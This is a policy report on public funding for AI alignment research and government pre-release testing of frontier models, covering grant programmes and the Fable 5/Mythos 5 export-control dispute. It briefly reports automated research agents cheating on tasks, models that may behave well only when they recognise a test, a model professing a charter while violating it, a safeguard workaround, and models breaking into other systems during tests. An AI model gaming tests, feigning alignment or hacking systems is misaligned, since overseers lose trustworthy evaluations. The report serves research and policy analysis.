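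A grant to improve a model's score on an existing safety test is therefore worth less than it was. Developers can now do much of this work cheaply with their own models, and would probably do it without public money. They can also do it on models that outsiders cannot access. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its safety score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released.

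Other grants may have become more valuable, because the agents relied on public tests and published research. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. When the researchers removed the review of earlier research from one experiment, the agents closed about 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though a single run is weak evidence. A grant for a new test or a new line of research could now help thousands of automated experiments as well as a few human readers.

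frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people must still decide what to measure, and some questions are hard to turn into a score. Chen and colleagues add that their agents would have nothing to work towards on a new kind of failure that had no test yet. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar weakness in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

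Someone also has to check the results. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon, which often left researchers with false impressions. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 2.4% of their agents' attempts. They also found the small models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, although each drop was within the margin of error.

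*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. The risk is greatest where only human judgement can catch a mistake. Public money could pay for independent researchers to repeat important automated experiments, because a company has less reason to fund this checking when the original results favour it.

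### Which form of payment suits which problem

Besides giving grants, a government can support safety research by buying the work under a contract, offering a prize, providing computing credits or appointing a manager to direct a programme.

| Form | What the funder decides in advance | When the support arrives | Problem it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A broad subject | Mostly before or during the work | An open question on which researchers know better than officials what to try |
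| Contract | The product or service | As the supplier delivers | A well-defined task, such as building a test |
| Prize | The result and how to judge it | After someone achieves the result | A goal that is easy to check and has many possible solutions |
| Computing credits | How much computing time each researcher gets | During the work | Experiments by people who already have salaries |
| Directed programme | A technical goal | In stages, which the manager can stop or change | A problem whose parts have to work together |

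A grant suits research where nobody yet knows which approach will work, such as research into why models deceive people. The funder accepts that the results may disappoint or may answer a different question from the one in the application. A contract is better when officials know what they need. In 2024 AISI funded Epoch AI to study how AI researchers expected their own work to be automated. A government can specify a study like that in advance and refuse to pay if the supplier does not deliver it.

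The problems that Chen and colleagues gave their agents would suit a prize. A government could publish a small model with a known fault and pay whoever corrected it best without damaging its other abilities, using a hidden test to choose the winner. Entrants would pay for their own failed attempts, which would favour companies and well-funded laboratories. Automated researchers could also submit hundreds of methods, so the organisers would need to retest the leading ones to rule out luck.

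Computing credits would help a university group that has staff and a good idea but cannot afford the $15,000 a month that some projects need. They would not help a group that cannot hire anyone, and they could be wasted if the obstacle is access to a company's model.

A directed programme might suit building a complete system for supervising AI agents, with one team writing the monitoring software, another trying to defeat it and a third measuring the results. The manager can end a project that a new model has made pointless and move the money elsewhere, which is difficult with a two-year grant. But the programme depends on one person's judgement, and the TASTE experts often disagreed about the science even after discussing it. A funder could reduce that risk by giving the same problem to two managers with different views of how to solve it.

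## Grant programmes in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is probably the largest government-led funding call devoted to alignment research. OpenAI, one of its funders, describes it in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* as among the largest efforts to fund independent work on the subject. American and European agencies have mostly supported AI safety under broader headings, such as trustworthy AI.

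### The Alignment Project from call to award

The project began with over £15 million from AISI and its partners, which included Canada's AI safety institute, several foundations, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the research had to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world could apply, and AISI encouraged people who had never worked on alignment to do so.

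Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Davidson (2025) reported in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. AISI researchers offered advice throughout. Companies could receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the business.

The conditions in AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) favoured established teams. Grants could fund a doctoral student's work on the project, but not a full four-year doctorate or training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. AISI paid monthly in arrears, so a small organisation needed enough cash for a month's salaries. The programme was therefore better suited to bringing experienced economists or mathematicians into alignment research than to training new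 researchers.

Applicants first submitted an outline of no more than 500 words describing the problem they wanted to solve. AISI's "research sponsors", specialists assigned to the proposals, judged these outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, likely practical use and the team's ability to do the work. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with a sponsor's help. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, since a sponsor might favour one they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions.

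AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The first stage, which was based on short outlines, eliminated about seven of every eight applicants, and nearly 60% of those shortlisted won a grant. The published timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist. Experts in the TASTE study often disagreed about much longer proposals, so AISI probably rejected some good projects at the first stage.

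The winners included projects that an AI company would have been unlikely to fund. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could influence the behaviour of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

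### The £27 million and the missing second round

New funders, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI safety institute, joined before AISI announced the awards in February 2026. Official accounts differ on how much of the enlarged fund was awarded. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, puts the first-round awards at over £27 million for more than 60 projects. But in February, AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both described £27 million as the total funding "available". In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the funders were distributing "up to £27m", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The safer reading is that £27 million is the size of the fund. AISI may have committed all of it since then, but the earlier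 statements do not show that it had done so when it announced the 60 awards.

If the whole fund went to those 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, but the true average may be lower. Before the new funders joined, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that funding them would take another £13 million to £17 million. With the original £15 million, that comes to roughly £300,000 per project, or £18 million for 60 projects. The winning projects may have been more expensive than the others, however, so the whole fund may still have been spent.

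AISI and the government both said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but none seems to have opened. AISI now says it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Part of the reason may be that the people who ran the first round have left. Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of its alignment research. Its first funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, the entire Alignment Project is worth about $36 million, a third of the guaranteed sum.

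Private money on this scale makes it harder for a public programme to fund work that would not have happened otherwise. Resolution plans to give some of its grant to outside researchers, who might otherwise have applied to AISI. It also acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other organisations. A second public round would have the greatest effect if it funded people or topics that Resolution and Coefficient Giving were unlikely to fund.

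### Money from companies whose models AISI tests

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also support it. AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that, before releasing the models, both companies had fixed weaknesses AISI found in them, according to Parallel Parliament. AISI therefore benefits from donations by companies whose models it tests.

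Critics can object that AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company whose money it may want again. Researchers who hope for another grant might also avoid a project that could show a funder's model to be unsafe. Neither would need instructions from the company. Less directly, company money could shift the programme towards research that helps companies sell their models.

The programme's rules partly address this objection. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. OpenAI says its money did not influence selection and only increased the number of projects that could receive grants. AISI had already reviewed the applications when it sought more money, which supports OpenAI's claim. But the rules also let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and restrictions on publishing results may depend on which funder is paying. The rules cover only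 the grants, so they do not prevent AISI from treating a donor's model leniently in a test.

Some of the advisers have ties to organisations involved in the programme. Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the 60 grants. LawZero is developing a system designed to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Zico Kolter, another adviser, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the programme's research focus, and there is no evidence that either man voted on a grant in which he had an interest. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best qualified to judge proposals often run the organisations that submit them. AISI could address much of the suspicion by publishing who took part in each decision and which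 funder paid for each project.

Refusing company money would also have a drawback, since the programme would probably have funded fewer projects without OpenAI's contribution. At £300,000 to £450,000 per project, that contribution could pay for roughly 12 to 19 of the 60 grants, and Irving's appeal suggests that AISI had more good proposals than it could afford. It is unclear how much the contribution added to safety research as a whole, because OpenAI might otherwise have spent the money on its own safety staff.

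### AISI's smaller grants and ARIA's programme

AISI had already run a smaller scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These grants fund research on what happens when hospitals, banks or energy grids come to depend on AI, including failures that testing a single model would not reveal. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute* page on the scheme says one aim is to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". That is a sensible way to support work that would not otherwise happen, because unfamiliar groups are less likely to have other funders.

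The government originally announced £8.5 million for the scheme. In the first phase, AISI chose 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*. Cummings puts the total at about £4 million, which would require nearly every project to receive the maximum. Cummings also reports plans for later rounds with larger awards.

The Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme that opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as criminal misuse of AI and attacks on safeguards. The money could support at least 25 projects if AISI spent all of it. The closing date was 1 August 2025, according to the government's listing service, Contracts Finder (2025). In *Grants*, AISI asks applicants to the fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five criteria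 do not include this requirement, although its applicants must declare money from other sources. AISI could learn more by asking applicants whether they had sought money elsewhere and what they would do if AISI turned them down.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is larger than any of these, with a budget of £59 million, and more specific in its approach. It aims to have an AI system produce a plan, for instance for balancing an electricity grid, and a mathematical proof that the plan stays within agreed safety limits. A simpler program would check the proof, so engineers would not have to trust the AI system that wrote it. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on formal verification (proving that a system meets a precise specification) and on the mathematics needed to write such specifications.

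The proof would cover only a mathematical model of the grid. If the model left out a type of equipment failure, the plan could satisfy the proof and still cause a blackout. ARIA also intended to spend £18 million on a new organisation to develop the machine-learning side of the programme, but later dropped the idea and concentrated on the mathematical tools.

ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information about ARIA's projects from reaching the company, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from decisions. Because so much of ARIA's research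 concerns or uses AI, a chair who withdrew from every decision that could affect Anthropic might have to miss a large part of the agency's work.

### American programmes

The closest American equivalent to the Alignment Project was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which NSF launched in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, Good Ventures. The partners planned to spend about $20 million over two rounds, with grants of up to $800,000 for researchers at American institutions. NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards that autumn. The programme covered any system with a component that learns from data, including robots and self-driving vehicles as well as language models.

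NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of making a system better at ordinary tasks. A proposal to make a self-driving car recognise more road signs would probably not qualify, while one to help it detect unfamiliar conditions and stop safely might. The rule addressed the complaint that safety grants can end up funding more capable AI.

The partnership made it difficult to judge how much of the research would have been funded anyway. Open Philanthropy already funded AI safety research and might have given the same money to some of the same researchers. But NSF could reach university scientists who did not follow the foundation's calls for proposals, and many academics value an NSF grant for their careers. The partnership may therefore have attracted new researchers even if it added less money than its total suggests.

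NSF took the last applications in early 2024, and the programme has no direct successor. NSF and NIST still support related work through a five-year, $20 million institute on trustworthy AI, which began in 2023 and is led by the University of Maryland. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, to be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with NSF and CAISI, but gave no budget for it.

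DARPA funds ambitious military research, often through contracts, and its programme managers set the technical goals. Its AI safety work concentrates on reliability and security. One programme developed defences against images and other inputs designed to fool AI systems. Another, AI Quantified, aims to develop mathematical methods for predicting when a system will work, and a third, SABER, assembles teams to attack AI systems intended for the battlefield. These programmes could produce methods that civilian developers also use. But their managers choose problems for military reasons, so an academic who wanted to study why chatbots flatter their users would need another funder.

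DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition with $29.5 million in prizes for software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI provided support, including access to models. In the August 2025 final, the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task.

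The 18 real flaws are better evidence of an effect than a count of prizes or papers, because each was a weakness in software that people were already using. The competition gave teams a reason to examine those programs. But other groups, including Google, were developing similar tools, so somebody might have found the same flaws later. In that case, the added benefit was finding them sooner, which could still be valuable if the repair came before an attack.

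### Horizon Europe

The European Union funds AI safety mainly through Horizon Europe. The Commission publishes topics in a work programme, groups of organisations apply, and independent experts score their proposals on scientific quality, expected impact and plans for carrying out the work. A group must usually include independent organisations from at least three countries, including at least one EU member state. British organisations have been able to compete for most of this money since the UK joined the programme as an associated country in 2024.

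The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), which started in 2022, received more than €7 million under one of these calls. It connected universities, research institutes and companies working on technical robustness, privacy and human control of AI systems. TrustLLM, a project of similar size, aimed to build reliable and efficient language models for European languages, especially Germanic ones. It is partly a safety project and partly an attempt to give Europe its own models.

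EU calls use "trustworthy AI" for a wide range of goals, including fairness, privacy, explanations that people can understand, and resistance to errors. These matter for a hospital choosing diagnostic software, but much of the work has little bearing on whether a frontier model might deceive its developer. Counting the whole Horizon budget for trustworthy AI as alignment funding would therefore greatly overstate what the EU spends on alignment. The AI Office's €9.08 million tender for technical help with evaluating models is a public contract, so it does not belong in the total for grants.

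| | Alignment Project (UK-led) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Horizon Europe calls (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Fund of over £27 million | About $20 million planned | No separate total for AI safety; several million euros for a typical project |
| Usual grant | £50,000 to £1 million per team | Up to $800,000 per project | One grant shared by a group of organisations |
| Who could apply | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | Mainly American universities and non-profits | Groups from EU and associated countries, with some outside partners |
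| Topic | Alignment and control of advanced AI | Safety of any system that learns from data | Trustworthy AI, broadly defined |
| Position in late 2026 | Closed, with no similar round expected this year | Closed to new applications | Calls continue under changing topics |

The British programme was the most open to foreign applicants and the most focused on alignment. Funding the best applicants in the world makes sense if the aim is safer AI, because any country may benefit from research published elsewhere. This policy is harder to defend to voters who expect British research money to create British jobs. Some partners had similar concerns. Canada limited its contribution of up to $1 million to Canadian research, and Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers were chosen for this funding.

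Horizon Europe requires several countries to work together, which can combine expertise that no single university has. It also means that researchers must find partners before applying. Three of the Alignment Project's grantees work at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, so some researchers with access to Horizon money also applied to the British call.

### What the first grantees have produced

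Most grants from the Alignment Project are less than a year old, so there are few results. The Tübingen team has two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026). This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. The announcement is evidence of activity, but it doesn't show what the researchers would have done without the grant.

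One grantee has already produced a substantial finding about alignment midtraining, a method for giving a language model good motives before developers teach it to answer users (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*). After the model has learned from an enormous collection of text, developers train it on documents that describe how an AI system should behave. They hope it will apply those principles in situations that later training does not cover.

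The researchers invented a task in which a model chooses ships for a trading route. They trained one version on documents about following a charter of rules and another on documents about maximising profit. They then gave both versions 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time, which showed that the documents had shaped how each version interpreted identical examples.

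The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter version followed the charter's rules only 13% of the time. When asked in conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviews with the model would have missed the change.

The method also worked poorly for rules that the later examples left out. The examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. On the other two, midtraining raised one model's compliance rate from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. Both models fully learned the five demonstrated rules, with or without the documents about the charter. The weak results on the omitted rules are the more worrying ones, because developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation a powerful model might meet.

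The study used an artificial task and models with at most 110 billion parameters, and AI companies may have better, unpublished versions of the method. It still shows that a plausible alignment method can fail after a small change in the training data.

Even so, the paper is weak evidence that public funding led to research that would not otherwise have happened. The Alignment Project funded the work jointly with Coefficient Giving, which might have paid for all of it, and one of the six authors works at Resolution, which Coefficient Giving also supports. Public money may have made the experiments larger or earlier, but the finding alone is not enough to tell whether it did. It is also not yet known whether any developer has changed its training because of the result.

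AISI could best measure the programme's effect by following up the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win a grant. It could ask them, a year or two after the decision, whether they found other money, carried out a smaller project or gave up. If 30 of the 41 had gone ahead with much the same research, most of the winners could probably have done so without a grant too. AISI could also use the final panel's scores to compare projects just above and just below the funding line. With only 101 finalists, that comparison could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one, as happened in New Zealand's lottery. A survey of the unsuccessful applicants would be cheap, and would be more reliable if AISI began it before they forgot what they had planned.

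## Agreements that let governments test AI models

Governments get access to unreleased AI models through evaluation agreements with developers, not through research grants. American and British law does not require developers to sign these agreements. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access under the AI Act.

Four other arrangements also let outsiders examine a company or its products.

| Arrangement | How it starts | What a bad result can lead to |
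|---|---|---|
| Evaluation agreement | The developer and a government body both consent | The developer decides whether to change or delay the model |
| Audit | A company hires an auditor, sometimes because a law or a customer requires it | The auditor reports that the company does not meet a standard |
| Inspection | An official uses a legal power to examine the company | The official orders changes or seeks a penalty |
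| Licence | The company applies for permission that it needs by law | The authority refuses, and the company may not release the model |
| Purchase | An agency wants to use the model | The agency buys a different product |

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, such as a list of required safeguards, but government testers can work without one because they may simply want to know how well a model breaks into networks. The White House turned to audits in late September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The four-point plan concentrates on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet citing the White House, reports in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards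 by 2027* (2026) that the companies are to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor. Each auditor would work for the company that hired it, so the plan does not in itself give government testers access to a model.

### From signature to release

The simplest agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what both sides intend to do and usually has no legal force. A joint research agreement is more formal. American agencies have a standard version, the cooperative research and development agreement, which Congress created in 1986. It lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment, but not money, to a project with a company, and it protects the company's trade secrets.

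The developer then has to give the testers access. Usually the model stays on the company's computers, which makes theft less likely, and the testers send it questions over the internet. But the company may be able to read the questions, and testers cannot enter secrets about nuclear weapons into a private company's system. The model has to run on a secure government network for tests that involve such secrets. The newest American agreements allow testing in classified settings.

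Testers often need a version of a model with weaker safeguards than the one the public will use. Suppose they give a model 100 hacking tasks. The public version refuses 95 and completes two, while a version without safeguards completes 60. The public version's result shows how much help an ordinary user would get, and the other result shows what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. Testers who saw only the public version might conclude that the model was bad at hacking.

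A model without safeguards is also riskier to hand over, so the developer will want to know who can use it, where the government will keep it and what happens to the records. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

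After testing, the government body reports to the developer, which may ask for another test before deciding whether to release the model. If the developer has kept training the model in the meantime, the results describe an older version. An agreement can address this by requiring the developer to say what has changed and to leave time for a retest, but a company trying to release before a competitor has a reason to keep the testing period short.

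### American agreements since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first memoranda, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for the institute to have access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies also planned joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute intended to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

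NIST presented the memoranda as part of President Joe Biden's AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, in January 2025, but his administration kept the testing partnerships and renegotiated them to match its AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to the centre. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

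The 2024 announcement was about safety research in general, while NIST's later *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* focuses on national security and lists a clearer view of international competition in AI among the benefits. Staff from across the government may take part in the tests. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

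CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total includes tests done after release, so it does not show how often the government tested a model early enough to influence its release. It is also unclear whether separate cyber and biology tests of one model count as one evaluation or two.

Coverage is also incomplete. The two announcements name five developers, and Meta is not among them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. A developer could therefore receive a worrying report and release the model anyway without disclosing the findings.

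### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after months in which Anthropic's Mythos models had shown an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version makes testing voluntary and much shorter.

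Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the system. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST has only a consulting role.

The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still test such a model under its separate agreements.

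A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get access so that they can repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

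The text that the White House published counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as a period before the later public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, government testing could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public gets the model. The order's wording leaves it unclear when the 30 days should begin if the developer skips the release to trusted partners.

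The order sets no penalty for companies that don't take part. Section 3(c) says that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model, but this limit applies only to the powers that Section 3 creates. The order also gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

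The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Companies that take part may have to answer more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and discussed it with AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, notes that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

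The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

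Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings. According to attendees cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Reports differ on how much say the companies had. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited in Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). But sources told Semafor that these companies had not seen details before the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the companies had read an early draft but not the final text.

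The exclusion of open models is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release matters more for them. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it cannot recall the copies, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can add safeguards or shut it down if testers find a problem after release. The exclusion may be meant to spare smaller developers and academics, or it may reflect the fact that many of the strongest open models come from China and are beyond the reach of an American agreement.

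Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions were known, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the United States. That reason does not apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who sees the results or how a company can challenge a decision. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmarking process and threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

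This secrecy favours large companies. A start-up training its first powerful model cannot easily tell whether the government will want to test it, while its biggest competitors have read the rules and may have helped to write them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

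The government has also not published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could help a company commercially as well as protect its systems. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, recommends in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NIST write and publish these criteria. The federation also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. It wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments.

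The NSA seems to want access to AI models from more than a few companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the developers taking part.

### British agreements

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test their models before release. The agreement was not legally binding, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not yet given the British institute early access. Cooperation improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

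AISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Neither is legally binding, and both cover much more than testing, including how AI could improve public services. The OpenAI memorandum also covers investment in British computing infrastructure. Google DeepMind's agreement of December 2025 focuses more on research, and provides for sharing models, data and ideas with AISI and for joint work on subjects such as how to monitor a model's reasoning.

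AISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model for testing or block the model's release. If a company refuses access, AISI can test the public version after release, like any other customer, but it would have to defeat the safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. The tests would also come too late to prevent early misuse.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the intention in the King's Speech that July. Parliament does not seem to have passed an Act giving AISI such powers. A narrower proposal from November 2025 would let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Making such images is a crime even for a tester, so the change would remove a legal obstacle to testing, but it would not force any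 developer to cooperate.

Britain's access also depends on American policy, because most of the developers it works with are American. AISI helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the model, which on its face included British government testers. If the secret American framework also restricts sharing with foreign governments, as Conner thinks possible, a developer might be unable to give AISI a model even if it wanted to.

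### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 challenges the claim that American testing is voluntary more than any earlier case. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Before the release, the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Government, private and company testers spent thousands of hours on them in total and found no universal jailbreak.

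On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. American rules can treat giving such technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the controls applied to foreign users everywhere and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it could comply in time only by shutting off both models for everyone. The Congressional Research Service describes the government as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access", but the government required a ban only on foreign nationals.

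The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery, saying that the method revealed a few software flaws that weaker models could also find, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The difference matters because a minor bypass would hardly justify withdrawing a product worldwide. The government's letter did not detail its concern, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the Amazon report.

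Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds like a licensing decision. In July, a White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases, according to a CNBC report reproduced in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But CNBC's other sources said the administration was deciding which organisations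 could use the newest models.

In late June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of government-approved customers because the administration asked it to, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI could legally have refused, but its main competitor's best models had just been offline for two weeks, and its managers could reasonably have wondered whether a refusal would lead to the same treatment.

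Five Democratic senators asked the administration in August what standards it uses to judge whether a model is a security risk, which law allows such export controls, which agencies decide and how a company can appeal. Clear answers would make it easier for companies to refuse later requests, because they would know what the government could do in response.

### When the government is also a customer

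Selling to the government can make a company less free to refuse a test, even if no official threatens it. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from federal contracts, and a government test would delay its next model at a cost of $50 million. If its managers think refusing would raise the chance of losing the contracts by three percentage points, the expected loss from refusing is $60 million. They should therefore accept the test even if they expect to learn nothing from it, whereas a developer with no federal contracts would refuse it.

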